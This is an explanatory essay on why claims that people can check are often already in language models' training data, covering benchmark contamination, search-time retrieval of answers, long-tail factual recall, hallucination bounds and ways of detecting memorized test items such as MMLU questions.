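# Why claims that people can check tend to be familiar to trained models

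## Why claims that people can check are often in the training data

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, which sets its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. People then use the model to answer questions, write software and advise on decisions. To find out how far to trust it, they usually give it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and count how many it gets right.

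A person who wants to check a date can look in an encyclopedia, and the model's developers had probably collected the same encyclopedia for training. The answer may therefore have been in the training data long before anyone asked the question. A high score on such questions may overstate how often the model is right about matters that nobody has written up. Those are often the matters people most want help with, because they cannot look up the answers.

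A claim is *documented* if its answer appears in writing that a person or a web crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) could reach. It is *familiar* to a model if the model's training data contained the answer or something close to it, and *novel* if the data did not contain the answer in any wording. A documented claim can still be novel to a model whose developer did not collect or keep the writing that contains the answer. Familiarity does not guarantee *memorization*, which means that the model has stored particular training content and can reproduce it, word for word or in substance. *Contamination* means that the training data include test questions, their answers or close variants. *Inflation* is the amount by which measured accuracy exceeds accuracy on comparable novel claims.

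### How developers train a language model

Most AI companies don't publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published everything it used for its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training.

The longest stage is pretraining. A program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. For Olmo 3, this continued for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Although nobody marks answers right or wrong at this stage, a page that says a treaty dates from 1648 makes the model more likely to complete that sentence with 1648, and a page with an exam question and its solution makes it more likely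 to give that solution. About 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, nearly 14% from academic PDFs and about 7% from computer code. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied only 0.04%, though other websites repeat much of what they contain.

Ettinger and colleagues followed this with 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material, much of it machine-written. Nearly 6% was question-and-answer items generated from Reddit, and another 3% was items generated from Wikipedia. A record that was in the pretraining data as prose could therefore appear again in the format of a test.

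Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The developers fine-tune the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally apply reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring text more probable. With *verifiable rewards*, the grader is a program that compares the final answer with a stored one or runs the model's code against prepared tests. This works at large scale without human readers, as long as someone supplies tasks that a program can grade.

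### Four routes from checking to familiarity

People check claims against reference works, newspapers, scientific papers and official pages, which crawlers also collect for training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that a web search returned the correct answer for 25.3% of 513 questions sampled from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Developers' filters may increase this overlap. Ettinger and colleagues scored web pages with a classifier whose examples of good text included chatbot conversations and ELI5, a set of questions and explanations from Reddit. They then repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times in the training data. Such a filter plausibly favours pages that explain something in answer to a question, which are also the pages people want when they check a claim.

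Checking a claim also produces new writing. For example, an examiner writes an answer key, a student posts the question with a worked solution on a forum, or a fact-checking outlet publishes a verdict with its reasons. PolitiFact, an American outlet, has published such verdicts on political statements since 2007. For *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) crawled its public archive up to October 2024 and collected more than 24,000 rated claims. The more often people check a claim, the more copies of its answer a crawler can find. This matters because models answer trivia questions better when more training documents contain the answer.

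Checkable claims also enter the training data through the choice of training tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a grader, so developers pick tasks they can grade. AI researcher Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* turns this into a rule of thumb, "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Five properties make a task verifiable in this sense: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it ranks solutions by degree instead of only passing or failing them. A sudoku has most of these properties by nature. Other tasks gain them when someone prepares the check beforehand, such as an answer key for a competition problem or test cases for a programming exercise.

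Wei observes that nearly every popular benchmark of the past decade has the first four properties. These properties make a task useful for building both tests and training environments, so developers will often have trained a model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark. This is a loose law, since Wei measures neither verifiability nor ease of training. The main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far, but that record would include few failures on tasks that nobody can grade, because such tasks seldom become benchmarks.

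A model that can search the web can retrieve the record during a test, even if the record was not in its training data. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this on six medical benchmarks. They mainly studied Tongyi DeepResearch, an openly available agent (a model that plans and carries out a series of searches) whose queries and page visits they could inspect. A second model flagged cases in which a retrieved page contained both the question and its answer. This happened for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, but for only 23 of 2,450 in MedXpertQA, a newer set. On the three oldest benchmarks, the agent was right about 96% to 98% of the time once it had retrieved such a page.

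The effect on whole scores was smaller. Wang and colleagues estimated it at up to 4%, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists. Their estimate compares groups of questions that they assume are equally difficult, but the groups may not have been. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 84% on questions where its searches only listed sites that host benchmarks or exam questions, but 62% on questions where it found the text of the question without the answer. Seeing the text is unlikely to have lowered the score that much, so the questions in the second group were probably harder to begin with. Exposure also varies between agents. Tongyi DeepResearch found both the question and its answer for under 3% of the questions in MedQA, another exam-based set, while Google's Gemini Deep Research did so for 60% of a sample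 of 100.

### The item, its content and its type

Suppose a test asks what year the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War. The training data may include a quiz site with that exact question and its answer, 1648. Or the data may include a textbook paragraph about the treaties that diplomats signed in Münster and Osnabrück in October 1648. Researchers call this a *semantic duplicate*, a training item that has the same content as a test item but different wording. The data may also include thousands of questions about the dates of other treaties but nothing about this one, in which case the claim is new to the model even though the type of claim is familiar.

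A search for shared strings of text finds the quiz page but misses the textbook. A match with the quiz page can also mislead, because the page may print a question without its solution. Wang and colleagues added their judge model for that reason. On the one benchmark where they compared it with a full set of human annotations, it still missed about one case in six.

A model that has seen a test item or its content in training can answer correctly without the ability the test was meant to measure. A model that has stored the fact can still answer when someone rephrases the question, but one that has stored only the exact wording may fail. Practice on a type of task, by contrast, can produce a real ability. For example, a model trained on a million arithmetic problems may be able to solve new ones, and its score on the new problems then measures that ability. But the score gives little information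 about types of task that nobody could grade, and on which the model has therefore had less practice.

### Where checkability and familiarity come apart

None of these routes always works. Any computer can check the sum of two random 900-digit numbers, though almost surely nobody has ever written that sum down. A proof in a formal language can be checked step by step even if nobody has proved the theorem before, and AI systems have proved theorems that were open problems. Conversely, much writing makes claims that readers cannot check. Memoirs report conversations that had no witnesses. Websites recommend thousands of diets, though Wei points out that it would take years to establish whether a new diet benefits people in general.

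Documented claims can also be missing from a model's training data. Of 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, Ettinger and colleagues discarded about 85% as spam, badly formed text or text not in English. They took no web pages from after 2024, and their crawler for academic papers did not go behind paywalls. A court judgment in Portuguese, or an English one from 2025, would be missing even though it is easy to check.

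*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how many questions models could answer without searching the web. It first tested them on BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure facts that can take hundreds of web pages to find but very little time to confirm, and one of Wei's examples of easy checking. With search switched off, the best of six models still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Human annotators then wrote 335 new questions, each of which depended on a fact published within the previous 90 days. They drew on sources such as earthquake records, sports results and lists of software vulnerabilities, and left out widely covered events. Other people confirmed the answers on the web. Without search, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, the scores were still 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about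 as much effort for both sets. A correct answer without search does not prove memorization, since a model may guess well from general knowledge. But the low scores on recent, little-noticed facts show that a claim can be public, settled and checkable without being familiar to a model.

Models may retain little even from old, well-indexed records. DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 to rate more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Many of the verdicts had been on public pages for years. Standard models without search scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, which averages performance over the six ratings and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Search brought moderate gains. Summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best model to 0.90, but the summaries included the verdict, so this mostly shows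 that models can copy a rating from text they are given. The task was also harder than checking a fact, because a model could have stored everything relevant about a claim and still picked the neighbouring rating.

### How familiarity enters a measured accuracy

Someone who scores a model on checked claims usually wants to know about its accuracy on unchecked ones. Sort all claims by their level of familiarity, f. There may be only two levels, familiar and novel, or finer ones. Let a(f) be the model's accuracy at a level and P(f) the share of claims at that level, with separate values for checked and unchecked claims. Overall accuracy is the sum of P(f) × a(f) over the levels. Subtract one overall accuracy from the other, add and subtract the sum of P_unchecked(f) × a_checked(f), and the result is

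accuracy(checked) − accuracy(unchecked) =

Σ_f a_checked(f) × [P_checked(f) − P_unchecked(f)]

\+ Σ_f P_unchecked(f) × [a_checked(f) − a_unchecked(f)]

This is an identity, so it holds for any values. Labour economists use the same one, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to split wage gaps. The sum with the differences in P is the part of the gap that arises because checked claims are more often familiar. The sum with the differences in a is the part that remains at equal familiarity, for instance because checked claims are simpler or more sharply worded.

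Take a model that is right on 95% of familiar claims and 55% of novel ones, and let the mixes be as follows.

| Claims | Familiar | Novel | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91% |
| Unchecked | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 55% = 63% |

The tester measures 91% accuracy, but accuracy on unchecked claims is 63%. The 28-point gap comes entirely from the mix of familiar and novel claims, because accuracy at each level of familiarity is the same in both rows. Inflation is larger, at 36 points, because it compares the measured 91% with the 55% accuracy on novel claims alone.

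A tester who knew which of the checked claims were familiar could recover the 63% by measuring accuracy at each level of familiarity and weighting the levels 20 to 80. This requires an estimate of the 20%, which is hard to get, and the assumption that accuracy at each level is the same for checked and unchecked claims. If the model is right on only 45% of unchecked novel claims, because they belong to types of task that nobody could train it on, the true figure is 55%. The reweighted estimate is still 63%, and the tester can't detect the error from the checked data. Verifier's law is a reason to expect errors in this direction.

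Then there is noise. Among 100 checked claims only 10 are novel, and those 10 carry 80% of the weight. The standard error of the reweighted estimate, meaning the typical size of its sampling error, is

√(0.2² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 90 + 0.8² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 10) ≈ 0.126

or about 13 points. A rough 95% range runs from 38% to 88%. The raw 91% has a standard error of just under 3 points, so the misleading number looks much the more precise of the two. To bring the reweighted estimate to 3 points the tester would need nearly 1,800 checked claims with the same mix, because close to 180 of them have to be novel.

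### What one correct answer is worth

It is also hard to tell a good source from a bad one by asking familiar questions. Suppose a better source is right on 90% of novel claims and a poorer one on 50%, and both are right on 98% of the claims they remember. The better source is then 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 times as likely to be right on a novel claim, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that one is dealing with the better source by 1.8. For a remembered claim, this likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.98 = 1, so a correct answer leaves the odds unchanged.

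If each source has a 90% chance of remembering a question, the better source answers correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.972 and the poorer with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.932, a ratio of about 1.04. About 14 correct answers to such questions give as much evidence as one correct answer to a novel question. Starting from even odds, ten correct answers to novel questions raise the odds that a source is the better one to more than 350 to 1, while ten correct answers to questions it probably remembers raise them to about 1.5 to 1.

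Familiarity weakens the evidence from wrong answers less than the evidence from right ones. The poorer source is about 2.4 times as likely as the better one to get the probably remembered question wrong, compared with 5 times for a novel question. But such errors are rare. If we count right and wrong answers together and measure evidence by the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a tester who is in fact examining the better source needs about 23 of these questions to learn as much as from one novel question. This calculation assumes that the two sources remember equally well. If good judgment and good memory go together, as they may in larger models, a correct answer to a familiar question is somewhat stronger evidence.

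### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued about a closely related problem since the nineteenth century. A theory *accommodates* evidence its author used to build it, and *predicts* evidence its author did not use. William Whewell gave successful predictions special weight, while John Stuart Mill thought they impressed mainly the ignorant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both hold the same hypothesis, and the same 99 results agree with it, but betting on heads seems far wiser in the second case. Maher argues that the second person very probably has a reliable method, since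 the chance of guessing all 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)^99, while the first person's recital is no evidence of any method. A model's correct answer to a familiar question resembles the recital, because the model may be repeating an answer from its training data.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. The difference between the two people then nearly disappears, because anyone can see a pattern that may continue. Something similar should hold for models. A dozen correct battle dates are slight evidence that a model will get a thirteenth right, while a dozen correct sums are better evidence that it will get the next sum right, even if some of the dozen were in the training data.

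Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the advantage of prediction to overfitting. Observations contain errors, so a theory that fits them too closely also fits the errors and will predict new observations badly. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory on part of a data set and predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers on the whole. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, which Annie's good fit cannot provide. But if both theories are open to inspection, we can score them directly by the Akaike information criterion, and how Penny and Annie arrived at them adds no further evidence. The criterion takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a theory gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. On this view, accommodation is a defective method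 only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

When a person judges a language model by its answers, the history of those answers usually matters, because the answers alone don't reveal what produced them and few developers publish their training data. The parallel with a theory fitted to its data is imperfect, though. A model that has stored the true date of a treaty has not fitted an error, and the date will stay correct. Deborah Mayo makes a similar point about theories, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers. The average of a class's test scores is built to fit those scores, yet they support it as firmly as data can support anything. A memorized answer can likewise be correct without being good evidence about the model's answers to other questions.

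Critics such as John Maynard Keynes held that the timing of a prediction has no value in itself, and that theories with successful predictions merely tend to have independent grounds in their favour. The likelihood ratios above are compatible with that view. Novelty matters in them only because it rules out memory as an explanation of the correct answer, so a tester who could rule out memory another way would not need it.

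### Pretraining leakage

In AI safety research the problem appears in work on how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI with a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, let it label further examples, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. Then they compared this student with its supervisor and with a ceiling, the same large model fine-tuned on correct labels. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

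(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of the much older GPT-2.

Burns and colleagues warned that their results could be too optimistic because of what they called *pretraining leakage*. The student's pretraining data already contained examples of people performing such tasks well. Simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of the benchmarks, were very probably there in some form. The weak labels may therefore have done little more than steer the student towards things it had already learned. Knowledge beyond the human level would not appear in the pretraining data in this way and might be harder to draw out. Consistent with this worry, students recovered least when predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, a task whose data were internal to OpenAI. But that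 task also differed from the others in further ways, and the paper lists the cause of the weak result as an open question.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the importance of pretraining by repeating the experiment with hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two open model families. Students from early checkpoints did not surpass their supervisors, but students from later ones did, and the change was fairly abrupt. In the paper's mathematical model, students succeed only if the dominant pattern in the pretraining data overlaps sufficiently with the concept being taught. Neither result separates general concepts that the student learned in pretraining from answers that it simply absorbed.

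To test a case without leaked answers, Burns and colleagues used images. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right on 56.6% of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in named categories. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from pictures without labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 pictures, and the researchers used those labels to train a simple linear classifier on each student's internal representations, leaving the student itself unchanged. On 10,000 other pictures, the smaller student reached 60.7% accuracy, compared with 63.7% when its classifier was trained on correct labels, so it recovered 58% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that ceiling. The larger student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% with correct labels, and recovered 42% of the gap.

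Both students beat their supervisor although their pretraining had included no category labels, so leakage cannot explain the whole effect. How much of the result on language tasks leakage explains is still unknown, because the image experiment had no comparison student that had seen the labels in pretraining. People had also named the categories and could recognise them, and Burns and colleagues could calculate the ceiling only because somebody had already labelled the pictures correctly.

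## Trivia questions and the number of documents that answer them

If familiarity raises accuracy, a model should do better on questions whose answers appear more often in its training data. To test this, researchers need a model whose training data are public and a way to find the relevant documents in hundreds of gigabytes of text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this for factual questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. The models they tested are several generations old, so the accuracies they reported are out of date, but the relation they found between accuracy and document counts has held up better.

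### Counting the documents

Kandpal and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of queries that people had typed into Google. In one of their examples, "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence, the answer, as relevant. To find such documents, they ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over five text collections. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processors.

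A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. To see how often this happens, the researchers read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information, which gives the method a precision of about 60%. A count of 100 may therefore include only about 30 documents that state the answer.

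Each model saw four example questions with answers and then the test question, with no text to consult. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Accuracy also rose with the number of relevant documents in the other models and on Natural Questions. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

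Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models simply do better on famous subjects by counting the documents that mention only a question's subject, or only its answer. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but the correlation disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. For a question about Dante whose answer is Florence, training on many documents about Dante did not help much if almost none of them mentioned Florence.

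Kandpal and colleagues did not test novel claims. They discarded any question for which the program found no relevant document, because a count of zero probably meant that the entity linker had failed. Their lowest group therefore consists of facts that appear a few times in the training data. Accuracy on facts that never appear there is presumably lower still.

### Training a model without the answers

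Rare facts might also be harder for reasons unrelated to training data. To separate the two explanations, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. They sorted TriviaQA questions into groups by document count, drew 100 from each group and deleted every document relevant to any of them, about 30% of C4. They then trained a second model on what remained and asked both models the same questions.

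The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the difference was small because the first model had already got most of them wrong.

This supports a causal reading because both models were asked the same questions. If well-documented questions were merely easier, deleting the documents should not have made them hard. One weakness is that the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. To address this, Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would lower accuracy on those questions too. A better control would have been a set of equally well-documented questions whose documents they had kept. Since the general decline was slight and the loss on well-documented questions was large, the missing documents probably explain most of that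 loss.

Human answers give further evidence that questions with few relevant documents are not necessarily harder. Some Natural Questions items had answers from five people, each of whom could see the relevant Wikipedia text. Kandpal and colleagues compared one person's answer with the other four and found that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. They suggest this is because questions about obscure subjects tend to ask for simple facts and the Wikipedia pages are shorter. GPT-Neo models showed the same pattern when given the passage containing the answer.

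These people were reading the answers, not remembering them, so the result does not show that people can easily recall obscure trivia. Someone who checks a model's claim is also reading. With the right page open, a fact that appears in five documents takes no more effort to confirm than one that appears in 50,000, so the effort of checking does not indicate whether the model is likely to be wrong.

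### Which facts people ask about

Most TriviaQA questions concern facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents, probably because people who write quiz questions want others to have a chance of answering. A model's average score on TriviaQA therefore mostly measures its accuracy on well-documented facts.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, show how far such a choice of questions can shift a score. They ranked films, books, researchers and other entities by popularity, using votes or views where they could and otherwise the number of recorded facts or works. They then divided each ranking into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. On the film site IMDb, the head contained 767 titles, the torso 4,113, and the tail the other 7.5 million, or 99.94% of all titles. The researchers gave 16 models about 18,000 questions, split equally among the three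 groups, and told the models to answer "unsure" when they were not confident.

| Popularity of the subject | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong | Llama 2 (70B) right | Llama 2 (70B) wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 16.2% | 30.3% |
| Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 33.0% |
| Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

GPT-4 answered 59.3% of film questions correctly for the head, 55.0% for the torso and 10.9% for the tail. Picking films and film-makers roughly in proportion to their popularity would therefore give an accuracy of about 42%, while picking them at random from the catalogue, where nearly everything is in the tail, would give 11% or 12%. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the mix of familiar and unfamiliar claims.

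The table also shows that the two models behaved differently when they lacked the answer. GPT-4 answered "unsure" more often about obscure subjects than about famous ones, so it gave fewer wrong answers about the obscure ones. Llama 2 gave more wrong answers about obscure subjects than about famous ones.

Popularity is a convenient substitute for document counts when a developer keeps its training data private. Mallen and colleagues used popularity on Wikipedia in 2022 for a question set called PopQA. According to Kandpal and colleagues, they also found that accuracy was closely related to it. But this measures how popular the subject is, not how well known the fact is, and a famous film has many obscure crew members. Even on the most popular tenth of the head questions, GPT-4 was right only 46% of the time.

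Kandpal and colleagues' counts suggest that consulting a second model from another developer would do less to solve this problem than a tester might expect. The researchers ranked the TriviaQA questions by document count in each of their five collections, and the correlations between the rankings were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of the collections share sources, which accounts for part of the agreement, but developers' training sets share sources too. If a fact is rare in one model's training data, it is probably rare in another's, so when two models agree on a familiar claim and fail on an unfamiliar one, their results are not independent.

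Because of these correlations, a tester who cannot see a model's training data can estimate how familiar the model is with each question by counting the documents that answer it in an open collection. The counts should put the questions in roughly the right order of familiarity. Kandpal and colleagues used this method for GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI had not published, and also found that accuracy rose with the count.

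### Facts that appear only once

These results have a theoretical counterpart for the rarest facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, a model must produce false statements at a rate of about the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Their result applies to arbitrary facts that a model can't work out from a rule, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, but not to systematic ones, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

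The argument begins by estimating how much the training data leave out. Suppose ten documents each state one fact. Four state the same fact, three state another, and the last three each state a fact that appears nowhere else. One way to estimate the chance that an eleventh document will state a new fact is to set aside each of the ten in turn and check whether its fact appears among the other nine. For three of the ten it does not, so the estimate is 30%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

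A calibrated model assigns statements roughly the probability they have in real text. If 30% of new documents contain facts missing from its training data, the model has to leave at least about 30% of its probability for statements it wasn't trained on. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more statements about who ate what are false than true, so nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements.

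With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is

rate of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

where n is the number of documents, M is the share of them whose fact appears nowhere else, F is the number of true facts and H the number of plausible falsehoods. Take a million documents, of which 200,000 state a fact that appears only once, so that M is 0.20. Let the miscalibration be 0.02 and let there be 100,000 plausible falsehoods for each true fact. The last two terms are then 0.003 and 0.007, and at least 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 17% of what the model produces is false, although it never saw a false statement in training.

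The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, that each contains at most one such fact, and that all these facts are true. It also assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Assuming true data favors the model, since errors in the training data would only add to the false statements. The assumption about unseen statements matters more, because people's habits make some of these statements more likely than others. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can guess Tuesday's lunch correctly without having read about it. Kalai and Vempala prove versions with weaker assumptions, but *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of these becomes vacuous once the collection of documents is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

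The original result describes a model that generates text without a question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. As the theory predicts, false statements in the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) increased with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, and decreased when the experimenters deliberately made the model miscalibrated by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well.

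This theory does not explain most of what Kandpal and colleagues observed. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that appear several times in its training data, yet BLOOM-176B wrongly answered about three quarters of the questions that had around ten relevant documents. The answer was often in the data but the model had not retained it, so a model can be unreliable even on familiar claims. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia survey possible reasons in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). The simplest is that a fact changes the model's parameters only when it comes up in training, so a rare fact produces few adjustments, and later text on other subjects can overwrite them.

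The bound also weakens as a model becomes less calibrated. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, but post-training need not preserve it. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers only from a fixed database, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never state a falsehood. So a finished assistant does not have to guess about unfamiliar facts, and how often it guesses depends largely on how its developers trained it.

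### Rare facts in 2026

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem of low accuracy on questions with few relevant documents. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose linearly with the logarithm of their size. Extrapolating from this trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10^18) parameters to match human accuracy, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has.

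Progress since then has been faster than that line suggests, although nobody has repeated the measurement in the same way. The best current evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, and the company kept the ones that were hard for leading models. Models answer without search and are told to answer only if they are confident.

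When the test came out in November 2025, the best models answered 39% of the questions correctly. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68% on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. The real improvement is therefore probably larger than the difference between the two scores. Larger models may account for some of it, but developers have also changed their data and training methods, and they seldom publish enough to separate the causes.

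Leaked test questions probably don't explain the higher scores. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points. But that comparison can only detect familiarity with the questions. The answers to both sets come from published sources, and in the original version fewer than 2% of the questions depended on information that first appeared in 2025. The higher scores therefore show that models have become much better at recalling obscure documented facts, but they are not direct evidence about facts that nobody has documented.

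Retrieval has improved the answers users get more than it has improved the model's memory. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models three Wikipedia paragraphs that a keyword search had found for each question. This raised accuracy at every document count, most of all for rare facts. The search worked slightly less well for rare facts, but in principle one document is enough if the program can find it. Models in 2026 routinely search the web, so if a claim has been written up somewhere, the number of copies in the training data matters less than it used to. If the claim hasn't been written up, there is nothing to retrieve, and much depends on whether the model indicates that it lacks the answer.

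Artificial Analysis measures this with what it calls the hallucination rate. Of the questions that a model did not answer correctly, this is the share to which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

In 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported a rate of 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5, even though the model tied for the highest accuracy. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The most accurate model can still guess more than others. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard that autumn, but Gemini 4 Carbon had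 the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones).

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers score them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at mark answers only as right or wrong, so a model can only gain by guessing. They propose telling the model in advance that it will lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a level of confidence. The model then gains on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above t. Artificial Analysis' net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a t of 50%, so even a model that judged its own chances perfectly would give some wrong answers on this test.

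Differences in how often models guess are easy to miss on familiar claims. Suppose two models can each answer 80% of a set of questions correctly. Of the remaining questions, the first model answers 59% wrongly and the second 11%, and they decline the others. Then 87% of the first model's answers are right and 97% of the second's, so both look dependable. On a less familiar set, where each can answer only 20% of the questions, those figures fall to 30% and 69%. This assumes that each model guesses at the same rate on both sets and gives no partial answers. The rate may well vary with the subject, as it did for GPT-4 and Llama 2 in the tests by Sun and colleagues, so a tester would have to measure it on unfamiliar questions of the kind they care about.

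## MMLU exam questions and the signs that a model has seen them

Kandpal and colleagues could count relevant documents because their text collections were public. For most models, testers can't see the training data, but they can send the model text and read its replies. If the model has open weights, meaning that its parameters are public, they can also see the probability it assigns to every token. Researchers have devised several ways to look for familiarity using only this access.

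Researchers have tried many of these methods on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a public exam with about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, from high-school mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. MMLU has been online since 2020, and its compilers took many of the questions from practice exams that were already online. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leading models of early to mid-2024 scored 86% to 88% on MMLU.

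### Completing a question from its opening words

A model that has stored a question word for word should be able to finish it. Testers have used the same idea with past stock prices and published fixes for software bugs. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, used it to test whole datasets. They draw ten items at random, cut each one off partway and give the model two prompts. One names the dataset and asks for the rest of the item exactly as it appears there, while the other asks only for a continuation. They count the dataset as contaminated if the continuations are significantly closer to the real text when the prompt names the dataset. In a second version, GPT-4 compares the completions with the originals, and one exact match or two near-exact matches among the ten are enough to count the dataset as contaminated.

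The second version agreed with human experts 92% to 100% of the time, but the experts did not know what was in the training data either. Golchin and Surdeanu got better evidence by deliberately training GPT-3.5 on three datasets, all of which the method then detected.

One of their examples suggests how the test could go wrong. The text says that a dog chases a cat up a tree and "it" waits at the top. When the prompt named the dataset, GPT-4 produced the next sentence word for word: "The cat waited at the top." Someone who had never seen the dataset could easily have written the same sentence.

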